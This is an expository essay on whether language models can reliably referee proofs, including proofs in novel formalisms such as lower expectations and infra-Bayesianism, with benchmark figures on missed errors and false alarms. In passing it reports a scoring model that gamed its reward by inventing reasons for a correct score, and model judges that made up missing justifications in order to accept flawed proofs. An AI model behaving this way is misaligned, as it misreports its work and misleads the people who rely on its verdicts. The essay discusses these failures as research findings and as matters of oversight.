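# Can language models reliably referee proofs in novel, non-standard formalisms?

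## What it takes to referee a proof built on unfamiliar definitions

A mathematical proof derives a statement, step by step, from definitions and earlier results. Someone has to check a proof before other mathematicians rely on it. Journals give this job to a referee, a mathematician who reads the paper, judges whether the argument holds and reports to the editor. People now also use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check proofs. These models learn from very large collections of text, in which the usual definitions of probability or algebra appear many thousands of times. But some proofs rest on a formalism (a set of definitions, notation and rules for making and proving statements) that hardly appears in that text. A model checking such a proof cannot rely on having seen the theorem before, and it is an open question whether it finds the real errors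 or only reports plausible ones that do not exist.

In principle, a referee reads the definitions, checks that each step follows from them and from earlier steps, and reports where and why a step fails. Human referees seldom do all of this. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected 100 technical referee reports. Many of the editors said they would not read a paper line by line. They work out the overall structure of the argument, find its key steps, and spend their time on those and on anything that looks suspicious. One said that for the rest, a referee knows "from experience that this is a standard thing that's going to work". Even so, refereeing an average paper takes eight to ten hours. Referees rarely find plain mistakes. More often they find gaps, where they cannot follow how the author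 got from one line to the next.

These shortcuts work because experience is a good guide in a field the referee knows. They are risky with new definitions, because referees don't stop to check a step that looks standard, and it may not hold. Editors told Greiffenhagen that referees do look harder when a respected author moves into a new area. One editor reckoned that for some papers perhaps five people in the world can read all the details, yet a language model will write a report on any of those papers within minutes.

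### A worked example

Suppose an experiment has two outcomes, heads and tails, and write (1, 0) for a payoff of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. If heads has probability p, the ordinary expectation of a payoff f is p times its value on heads plus (1 − p) times its value on tails. Now suppose p is unknown, and let C be the set of all probability distributions on the two outcomes, one for each p from 0 to 1. The lower expectation E_C[f] is the smallest ordinary expectation of f under any distribution in C, so the average payoff is at least E_C[f] whatever p is. For this C, it equals the smaller of f's two values.

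Suppose an author submits the theorem that if E_C[f] = 0 and E_C[g] = 0, then E_C[f+g] = 0. The one-line proof is that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so E_C[f+g] = E_C[f] + E_C[g] = 0 + 0 = 0.

The theorem is false. Let f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). Then E_C[f] = 0, because p might be 0, and E_C[g] = 0, because p might be 1. But f+g = (1, 1), which equals 1 whatever happens, so E_C[f+g] = 1.

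The error is in splitting the expectation of the sum. That is always valid under a single distribution, but not under a set of distributions. Here the worst case for f is a coin that always lands tails, the worst case for g is a coin that always lands heads, and no coin does both. The inequality E_C[f+g] ≥ E_C[f] + E_C[g] still holds, because for every p the ordinary expectation of f+g is the sum of two ordinary expectations, neither of which can fall below its own minimum. Seamus Bradley's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives this as a basic property of what that literature calls coherent lower previsions, and interprets the lower prevision of a gamble as the most you would pay for it. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and judges by the worst case would pay nothing for a ticket worth a dollar on heads and nothing for a ticket worth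 a dollar on tails, but would pay up to a dollar for the two together.

Other familiar steps are still valid. For a constant c, E_C[f+c] = E_C[f] + c, because adding c to a payoff adds c to its expectation under every distribution, and therefore to the smallest of them. With f = (1, 0) and c = 5, the new payoff is (6, 5) and its lower expectation is 5. One may also take out a positive factor, but not a minus sign, because −f = (−1, 0) has lower expectation −1, whereas −E_C[f] is 0.

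Some sums do split. If h = (3, 1), then tails is the worst case for both f and h, so E_C[f+h] = 0 + 1 = 1. And where a proof requires only a lower bound on E_C[f+g], the inequality is enough. So a referee can't rely on either slogan, "expectations add" or "lower expectations don't add", and has to check each step against the definition.

### Four outcomes

A good referee rejects the one-line proof, points to the split, and explains that f and g can have different worst cases. Localization, in this sense, means naming the step that fails and explaining why, not just saying that the proof is wrong.

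Another referee is also right to reject the proof, but gives the wrong reason, claiming that a smallest expectation may not exist because C has infinitely many members. It does exist, because the expectation varies continuously as p runs from 0 to 1, endpoints included. An author who acts on that report will revise a correct step and leave the split unchanged.

A careless referee accepts the proof "by linearity of expectation". That is a missed error.

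A false alarm happens when the referee reports a valid proof or step as flawed. Suppose an author writes E_C[f+c] = E_C[f] + c and the referee objects that lower expectations are not additive. The objection is mistaken, but it rests on a fact and sounds expert, so an author who does not know the subject well could easily give in to it.

One report can contain several of these outcomes. A referee who raises ten objections, only one of which identifies a real error, has found the error, but its precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is one in ten. How much a verdict can be trusted depends on such rates and on the share of flawed proofs among those refereed. The scoring method also matters, because a test that records only "accept" or "reject" would count the objection about infinitely many members as a success. Some papers use "false positive" for a flawed proof that the referee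 accepts, while others use it for a sound proof that the referee rejects. The terms "missed error" and "false alarm" avoid this ambiguity.

It is sometimes unclear whether a flaw counts as a real error. *The Psychology of Peer Review* describes a theorem whose statement omits a hypothesis that the proof openly uses. The referee builds a counterexample to the literal statement, and the journal rejects the paper for a "fundamental flaw". The statement was false as written, but the mathematics was sound, and adding one sentence would have fixed it. Gaps in proofs raise the same difficulty. Authors who dealt with Greiffenhagen's editors often managed to fill them, but occasionally had to withdraw the paper. New formalisms probably produce more such cases, because readers have fewer shared conventions to help them supply what an author left out.

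### Proof assistants

Software can do part of the checking. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, provided that someone writes the definitions, statement and proof in its formal language. The reference manual of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, describes a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs. Users build proofs with more convenient tools called tactics. The kernel checks every tactic's output, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

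Most people who work in Lean build on Mathlib, its main shared library of mathematics. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, put its size in August 2026 at about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated. About 770 people have contributed, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in.

If someone wrote C and E_C in Lean, the kernel would reject the faulty split, however plausible its wording. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". If the person had typed "largest" instead of "smallest" in the definition of E_C, the kernel would certify theorems about the wrong quantity. Rothgang, imagining a future in which papers reach referees with certified proofs attached, added, "You would still need to review the definitions!" The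 definitions in a new formalism still need this review, whereas others have often already done it for well-known mathematics. For example, Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains.

### Three grades of unfamiliarity

How hard that reading is depends on what makes the definitions unfamiliar. In the mildest case, they describe a known structure under new names. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, built a test of this kind by renaming the identifiers in the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises on the basic facts of arithmetic. A reader can no longer tell from the names that the subject is numbers and addition. The mathematics is unchanged, so a solver or referee who works out what each new name stands for can translate everything back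 and use what they already know.

Refereeing is harder when an author defines a known concept in a different but equivalent way. Lower expectations are an example. Bradley starts from the set of gambles that a person would accept, rather than from a set of distributions. He requires the set to include every gamble that always wins and none that always loses, and to be closed under adding gambles together and scaling them up or down. The lower prevision of f is then the highest price at which the person would buy f. A theorem shows that lower previsions are exactly the smallest expectations over sets of distributions, so the two definitions agree.

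The proofs differ, though. With prices, the inequality for sums is nearly immediate, because anyone who would buy f for a and g for b would buy both for a + b. With sets of distributions, it takes the argument about minima. A step that needs no justification under one definition can therefore be a gap under the other. A referee who substitutes the definition they remember may object to a step that is valid under the paper's definition. If the paper is meant to prove that the two definitions agree, the same referee may also accept a step that assumes they do.

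New objects with no literature are the hardest to referee. Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's source code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), every result rests on ten definitions written in Lean. One defines the length of a proof as its number of symbols, and another expresses "provable within a given length" as a formula. Others define a "guard", the sentence that a program's search uses, and an "evaluator", which determines what a program plays. Several of these resemble definitions in logic textbooks. But a referee checking a lemma about the guard can't look the lemma up or compare the guard with an older version, so they have to work from the definition alone.

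Real cases do not always fit one grade. Lower previsions are not new, since work on them goes back at least to a 1961 paper by C.A.B. Smith. But they share the word "expectation" and the letter E with a far larger literature in which splitting the expectation of a sum is always right. A familiar name for an unfamiliar object may well be more misleading than a strange one, because a reader who sees a strange name is more likely to look up the definition.

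### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations routinely work with objects of this sort. The field seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agency, decision and belief to understand how advanced AI would behave. Much of this work appears on the forum LessWrong, whose *Agent Foundations* page lists posts on decision theory, agents that are part of the world they reason about, idealized learners such as AIXI, and several competing accounts of what an agent is. Much of the effort goes into finding the right definitions, so they keep changing.

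Infra-Bayesianism, one theory in this field, builds directly on lower expectations. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) starts from a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over a list of hypotheses and works best when the truth is on the list. An agent that lives inside the world cannot have a complete description of that world on its list. Infra-Bayesianism instead lets a hypothesis be a set of distributions, such as all those in which every other bit of a sequence is 0. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry calls such a set of distributions a credal set, and the theory's central object, the infradistribution, generalizes it further.

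A second familiar step also fails, which is the reason for generalizing further. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in.

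| Policy | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent does better to plan on saying "tails" even if the coin shows heads. If the coin then shows heads, a textbook update discards the branch that did not happen. Either answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". Diffractor and Vanessa restore that reason by keeping a record of the expected utility from the discarded branch.

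Their basic object is therefore a pair made up of a measure m, which resembles a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and a number b. The value of a payoff f is the smallest m(f) + b over a set of such pairs, where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. They warn readers to expect "a tower of novel concepts that build on each other". They have since declared the notation of these posts obsolete and recommended a newer introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb, so a referee in this area may have to ask which version of a definition the author is using.

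The rule about constants also fails for pairs, because adding c to f now adds c times the total of m, which need not equal c. For example, suppose a set has two pairs. In the first, m is twice the fair-coin distribution and b is 0. In the second, m is zero and b is 1. The payoff (0, 0) has the value 0, the smaller of 0 and 1. Adding the constant ½ to the payoff raises the value to 1, because both pairs now give 1, but splitting off the constant would have given ½. A referee who objects to that step is right here, but would have been wrong to object to it for C.

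## Theory: what a referee's verdict is worth

An author who receives such an objection wants to know how likely it is to be right. The most familiar measure, accuracy, is the share of proofs the referee judges correctly, not the chance that an objection is right. If 5 proofs in 100 are flawed, a referee who accepts every proof unread is 95% accurate.

Less obvious shortcuts also work. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that calls a proof incorrect if the problem mentions a triangle, correct if the text contains three dashes in a row, and incorrect otherwise. On 292 human-graded proofs, the rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs often failed at geometry, and the better models happened to separate sections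 with dashes.

### Base rates

The detection rate, d, is the share of flawed proofs that the referee flags. Flawed proofs that it doesn't flag are missed errors. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of valid proofs that it flags. People easily confuse the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are right. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive in about 86% of patients with prostate cancer. That figure is the test's detection rate, whereas its precision is the chance that someone with a positive result has cancer.

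Precision also depends on s, the share of flawed proofs among those submitted. Out of N proofs, sN are flawed, and the referee flags dsN of them. The other (1 − s)N are valid, and the referee flags a(1 − s)N of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels N:

precision = ds / (ds + a(1 − s))

If a referee flags 80% of flawed proofs and 20% of valid ones, then in a batch of 100 proofs, 30 of them flawed, it correctly flags 24 proofs and wrongly flags 14. Its precision is therefore 24/38, or 63%. Of the 62 proofs it passes, 6 are flawed, or about 10%. The table gives the same calculation for a batch with only 5 flawed proofs.

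| Out of 100 proofs | 30 flawed | 5 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs flagged | 24 | 4 |
| Valid proofs flagged | 14 | 19 |
| Precision | 63% | 17% |
| Reports that name the real error | 18 of 38 | 3 of 23 |
| Flawed proofs among those passed | 6 of 62 | 1 of 77 |

The same referee is 80% accurate in both columns, but most of its flags in the second column are wrong. It could be useful for first drafts but a nuisance for papers that several people have already checked.

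The row on real errors assumes that the referee names the actual error in three quarters of its true flags. Some such allowance is necessary because a referee can be right that a proof is flawed but wrong about why. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score proofs and noticed that it could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the reasons. They trained a second model to check whether the reported problems existed. With its feedback, the average quality of the first model's reports, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so a test of scores alone would have missed the improvement.

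Low base rates cause a similar problem in citation checking. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests AI tools that look for invented citations. The most precise independent tool wrongly flags just 5% of genuine citations, but if 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of its flags are right.

Their results also suggest that false-alarm rates can change on unfamiliar material. On papers published after its training data ended, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, although the rates of two Anthropic models with more recent training data barely changed. These results don't show how a new formalism affects a referee of proofs. But if a new formalism doubled the false-alarm rate in the first column to 40%, precision would fall from 63% to 46%.

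There is a case for using a single figure to choose between judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the average of the detection rate and the share of valid items passed, because it does not depend on s. In one of its examples, judge A catches 76% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and judge B catches 57% with a rate of 8%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, but 41% of B's flags are correct, against 32% of A's.

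Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different models misbehave, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct such rates for a judge's errors. If the referee above flags 38% of a batch, the share of flawed proofs is (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 30%. The correction doesn't show which proofs are flawed, so an author who has to work through the flags one at a time might reasonably prefer judge B.

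### Repeated runs

An obvious way to miss fewer errors is to run the referee several times and flag a proof if any run flags it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad problems that accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times out of five.

Suppose a proof is accepted only if three runs all pass it, and the runs err independently. The chance that all three miss a flawed proof is 0.2³, or 0.008, so the detection rate rises to 99%. The chance that all three pass a valid proof is 0.8³, or 0.512, so the false-alarm rate rises to 49%. With 30 flawed proofs in 100, that makes about 30 true flags and 34 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 accepted proofs is then flawed, but a flag is more likely to be wrong than right. Five runs would flag two thirds of all valid proofs. The olympiad system has a separate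 step that reviews the reported errors and can throw out false ones.

Kim and colleagues found the same drawback with citations. Models that could search several databases tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, and this more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate.

If the runs share their mistakes, adding runs changes neither rate much. Suppose every run catches the same four fifths of flawed proofs and misses the rest. The detection rate is then 80% whether there is one run or a thousand. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this problem for separately written versions of the same computer program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* summarizes their result: the versions cannot fail independently if some inputs are harder than others, and the problem gets worse as the difficulty varies more. Unfamiliar definitions could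 well produce errors that every run misses. For example, a model that treats E_C as an ordinary expectation will accept the false split of E_C[f+g] every time.

Real proofs seem to fall between these extremes. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that flagging a proof if any run flags it caught more errors but also flagged some valid proofs, whereas a majority vote changed almost nothing. If runs were independent, a majority vote of three would raise the detection rate of the referee above from 80% to 90% and cut its false alarms from 20% to 10%. Their result makes more sense if some errors are much harder to see than others. When a single run has a one-in-five chance of catching an error, at least one of three runs catches it about half the time, but a majority does so only about one time in ten.

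Using different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and measured how far their errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. They convert n judges with an average correlation r into an effective number of independent judges:

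effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five small open models, each run with two styles of prompt, made up ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21, which counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were far more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so they counted as only about 1.4. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how well a vote will do. Hossain and colleagues also did not test proofs. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

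Adding weaker judges can provide more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the larger group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of the three strong models alone. Agreement also cannot reveal errors that all the judges share, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a consistent shared error produces no contradiction.

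### Counterexamples

So far, the author has had to either trust a flag or ignore it. But the author can check a counterexample without knowing how often the referee is right or how many other runs agreed. If a report gives f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1) as a counterexample to E_C[f+g] = E_C[f] + E_C[g], the author can work out three minima, get 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and confirm that the equation fails.

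Requiring a counterexample also exposes false alarms. A referee who objects to E_C[f+c] = E_C[f] + c has to name a payoff and a constant for which it fails, but every choice satisfies the equation. In the batch with 5 flawed proofs, 19 of the 23 flags are false. If each came with a proposed counterexample, those 19 would take the author some time to check but would not lead to a wrong correction. Shao and colleagues observed that reviewing a reported problem is easier than finding one, for models as well.

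A counterexample may refute a step in a proof even if the theorem is true for another reason, and a gap in an argument may have no counterexample. The author also has to check a counterexample against the paper's definitions, which can take a lot of work when the objects are infinite or complicated.

Acceptances have nothing comparable. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one AI system to attack another's economic theory, points out that failing to break a claim does not certify it. If both systems rely on the same flawed lemma, the error goes undetected.

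### Does the model mean the same thing?

The calculations above assume that a model has stable, measurable error rates. Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that no measurement of these rates would be enough. Their argument adapts a puzzle about following rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein.

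1. A model learns from a finite number of examples and extends what it has learned to new cases.
2. Any finite number of examples fits more than one rule. Kripke's invented operation "quus" gives the same results as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number that nobody has yet reached.
3. A model may therefore have picked up a deviant concept, and no record of correct answers can exclude this. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.
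4. Among people this possibility is remote. They share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that such deviations are rare and easy to put right. Models share none of this, and they already respond in strange and unpredictable ways.
5. Mathematical justification requires more than a high probability of being right. Mathematicians do not count a probabilistic test for prime numbers as a proof, even when it is less likely to be wrong than an ordinary proof.

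Tanswell and Berg conclude that a model's word can never supply mathematical justification, however reliable it becomes.

The first three steps are hard to fault, but they apply to anyone who learns from examples. Tanswell and Berg know this, so they rest the argument on the difference between people and models, which is an empirical matter. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 studies of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and they acknowledge that newer models do much better. Their demand for more than probability also matters less to an author who only has to decide which step to reread, since a flag that is right 63% of the time is a good reason to look again.

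The argument is more useful as a warning about new definitions. Lower expectation is a realistic version of quus. When C contains a single distribution, the lower expectation equals the ordinary expectation, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The two concepts differ only when C has more than one member, so the examples in an ordinary probability textbook fit both. A model's excellent record on textbook probability is therefore no evidence about which concept it will use in a paper about lower expectations.

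### Are machine proofs harder to check?

Tanswell and Berg use an idea from the writer Cory Doctorow to question whether a person can reliably check the model's work. Doctorow distinguishes a "centaur", a person assisted by a machine, from a "reverse centaur", in which the machine does the thinking and the person watches for mistakes. People are bad at watching for mistakes, especially when mistakes are rare.

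Tanswell and Berg add that mathematicians learned to check proofs written by other people. Greiffenhagen's interviews showed that referees concentrate on the key steps and trust the author with the routine ones. According to Tanswell and Berg, a model can go wrong at any step, including ones that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent style hides the mistake. Checking therefore gets harder as models improve. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Someone would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and might still miss it.

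In the table, when 30 of 100 proofs are flawed, a person who rechecks every proof the model passed finds at most about one missed error per ten proofs. When only 5 are flawed, they have to read 77 proofs to find one. Checking a specific objection takes much less work, because it directs the reader to one step.

We don't know how much harder machine proofs are to check. Tanswell and Berg concede that their claim about human vigilance is too general to test directly, and cite eye-tracking studies suggesting that mathematicians do read line by line. Work on correlated errors also suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes. If so, those mistakes are not entirely arbitrary, and people could learn where to look for them.

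### Examples and formal checking

Both arguments look weaker if there are practical ways to tell which interpretation a model is using. One way is to ask it about cases where the likely interpretations give different answers. A model that gives 0, 0 and 1 for E_C[f], E_C[g] and E_C[f+g] in the coin example cannot be using the ordinary expectation under any single distribution. A few such questions would rule out the familiar concepts that a model is most likely to substitute for the new one.

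Tanswell and Berg would answer that a correct result in one context does not guarantee a correct result in the next. This is a fair point about models whose answers depend on context, since a model might compute the minimum correctly when asked and still split the sum halfway through a long proof. A better test is to plant a known error in a proof of the same kind and see whether the model finds it. It would still be logically possible for a model that passes to fail at line 1,389, but mathematicians accept that kind of possibility in their colleagues.

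Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who argues that a model's unreliability does not matter when the model writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated, because the proof assistant's kernel checks the result. Tanswell and Berg object that someone has to translate ordinary mathematics into the formal language, and if a model does it, the translation may be wrong. A rejection then means little, because translation can break a valid proof in many ways. An acceptance means more, but the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. Someone must check the translation, and Tanswell and Berg doubt that this is any easier than checking the original proof.

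That objection is strong when a model translates everything, but much weaker under Ringer's condition that people have already stated the theorem. If they have also written the definitions, the kernel may reject a proof that the model has garbled, but the model cannot change what the kernel certifies. People then have to read only the definitions and the statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

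## Controlled tests on contest and graduate-level proofs

Researchers test how well models referee proofs with familiar definitions by giving them proofs that experts have graded and counting the models' grading mistakes. Most of these tests use hard problems from mathematics contests and university exams, which concern polynomials, integers, graphs and other objects that appear throughout a model's training data. Language models wrote the proofs in most of the tests, so the errors are ones that models make naturally.

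### Missed errors and false alarms

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the Putnam competition and similar contests. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps as correct or wrong. They graded strictly, also counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and marked 780 steps wrong.

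Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same steps. They mainly report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on correct and on wrong steps. GPT-5 did best, at 87%. One can also work out the separate error rates from the reported figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 22% of the wrong steps and raised false alarms on about 12% of the correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, missed about 90% and raised false alarms on about 2%, because it marked almost everything as correct. In one typical missed error, a solution claimed that an equation held for every input after proving it for only one. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

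Newer models miss fewer errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on the same 200 solutions and counted a step as flagged if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps. They also had the model rewrite each proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check the modules one at a time. This caught about as many errors and wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. In one solution to a 2024 IMO problem, an early result says that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero members had the same sign, which doesn't follow, as the set {1, −2} shows. The model caught the error once the early result was placed right beside the lemma's proof.

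University mathematics is harder for models to judge. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from undergraduate and doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a Chinese student contest. Its VerifierBench section contains 888 model-written proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof in full and recorded both fatal errors, which break the argument, and recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. Eleven model configurations then judged the proofs without seeing a reference solution. The table shows six of the configurations, with missed-error and false-alarm rates calculated from the published accuracies.

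| Model | Missed errors | False alarms | Score on flawed proofs when reasons count (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 27% | 21% | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 33% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 5% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% | 35 |

These models differ more in strictness than in overall skill. In a batch of 100 proofs, 30 flawed, GPT-5.5's rates would give 22 true flags and 15 false ones, so 60% of its flags would be right. Claude Opus 4.8 would raise only 14 flags, 11 of them right, but about 22% of the proofs it passed would be flawed, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5. An author who wants a few objections that are likely to be right might prefer Claude Opus 4.8, while one who wants to rely on an acceptance would do better with GPT-5.5.

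All these rates probably look worse than they would on ordinary proofs, for two reasons. Kong and colleagues had an open model judge each candidate proof several times, and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. They also count a proof as flawed if it contains even one recoverable error, so a referee who notices a slip in notation and lets it pass is marked as having missed an error. Some of Claude Opus 4.8's 62% may come from such cases.

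### What models miss and what they wrongly reject

Kong and colleagues sorted the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted by the type of error.

| Error in the accepted proof | Number of proofs |
|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 |
| Wrong computation | 15 |
| Missing case or unfinished argument | 14 |
| Misread problem | 11 |
| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 |
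| Circular reasoning | 3 |
| Misapplied theorem | 1 |
| Other | 1 |

An unjustified leap is a step that states a substantial claim without proving it, often with a word such as "clearly". The counts do not show which errors are hardest to spot, because Kong and colleagues do not break down the errors that GPT-5.5 caught in the same way. For example, there may have been very few misapplied theorems to find. Still, nearly half of the accepted proofs contained a leap. The weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B had a similar pattern, with leaps in 100 of the 251 flawed proofs it accepted.

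*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can come to accept a flawed proof. Sometimes it repeats the faulty reasoning word for word and accepts it. At other times it identifies a missing justification, makes one up, and accepts the proof as if the author had supplied it. A sympathetic reader also fills in routine steps, but here the missing argument was the hard part of the proof.

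GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs. According to Kong and colleagues, it was too strict in 94 of these, objecting to an omitted routine step, an equivalent formulation, or a harmless choice of notation. Its false alarms were therefore mostly complaints about rigor, which an author can often answer by adding a line, rather than claims that a true statement is false.

GPT-5.5 was even stricter on harder material. Its false-alarm rate was 47% on 91 proofs of qualifying-exam problems, compared with 21% on VerifierBench as a whole. The sample is small, but GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rejected valid proofs more often there, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still accepted almost all of them.

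### How a strict prompt hides missed errors

Changing the prompt can have as much effect as changing the model. Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three sets of model-written olympiad proofs. Human experts had graded them, mostly on a scale from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counted as correct. Each model judged the proofs under three prompts: an open-ended one, one with a grading rubric, and a strict one called GIMO that requires checking every step.

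GIMO cut missed errors almost to zero for most models, but it also made them reject more valid proofs, so many that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell 27 points. Naik and colleagues suspect that models checking a proof step by step object to apparent problems that later parts of the proof resolve.

A model can miss few errors without any mathematical skill. A referee that rejects 95% of proofs at random misses only 5% of the flawed ones, but it also rejects 95% of the valid ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. If 30 of 100 proofs are flawed, then on average 30% of the proofs it rejects will be flawed, the same share as in the whole batch. A low missed-error rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. Kong and colleagues call a missed error a "false positive", while Naik and colleagues call it a "false negative".

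Averaged over the three prompts, the small models were only somewhat less accurate than the large ones. Balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the gap came from missed errors, which were 13 points more frequent on average among the small models, while false alarms were only 1 point more frequent. The small models were also less consistent. When Naik and colleagues asked for three verdicts on the same proof, some small models gave three matching verdicts up to 25 points less often than the best large ones.

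Naik and colleagues closed much of the gap with a panel of 12 calls to the same small model. Five calls use a general grading prompt, and the other seven each look for a different problem, such as theorems used without checking their conditions. The panel accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. With this panel, gpt-oss-120b had missed-error and false-alarm rates of 14% each on one of the three sets. Calling the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, which fits the earlier point that repeated runs tend to share their mistakes.

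Kong and colleagues' results show shared mistakes even more clearly. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on expert annotations and then accepted a proof only if all eight passes accepted it. On 94 proofs not used in training, the eight-pass rule reduced missed errors from 23% to 15% and raised false alarms only from 19% to 21%. If each pass had independently rejected 19% of valid proofs, the rule would have rejected about 81% of them. The passes must therefore have rejected mostly the same valid proofs.

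### Did the model find the right error?

A model can correctly reject a proof by luck, so some of the tests also scored whether it could locate the error. Pandit and colleagues asked models to name the first wrong step. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 90% on whole proofs but 71% on this task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 86% to 52%. Their scores on this task rose to 77% and 66% when they had to judge every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one flagged as the answer. Most of the stronger models gained from this, perhaps because it made them look at each step more closely.

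A model may identify the flawed step but give the wrong reason. In VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues had another model compare each report with the experts' comments. A wrong verdict scores 0. A correct rejection scores 1 if the report covers all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones, and 0.5 if its reasons are wrong or weak. The last column of the first table shows the average score on flawed proofs, multiplied by 100.

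The half point makes that column look better than it is. Out of 100 flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73 but scored only 55 points. It could have lost the other 18 points by missing a lesser error in almost every report, or by giving poor reasons in about 36 of them. We can't tell which from the average, so up to half of its correct rejections may have pointed the author to the wrong part of the proof. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 38 but scored 35 points, so its reasons for rejecting a proof were usually good.

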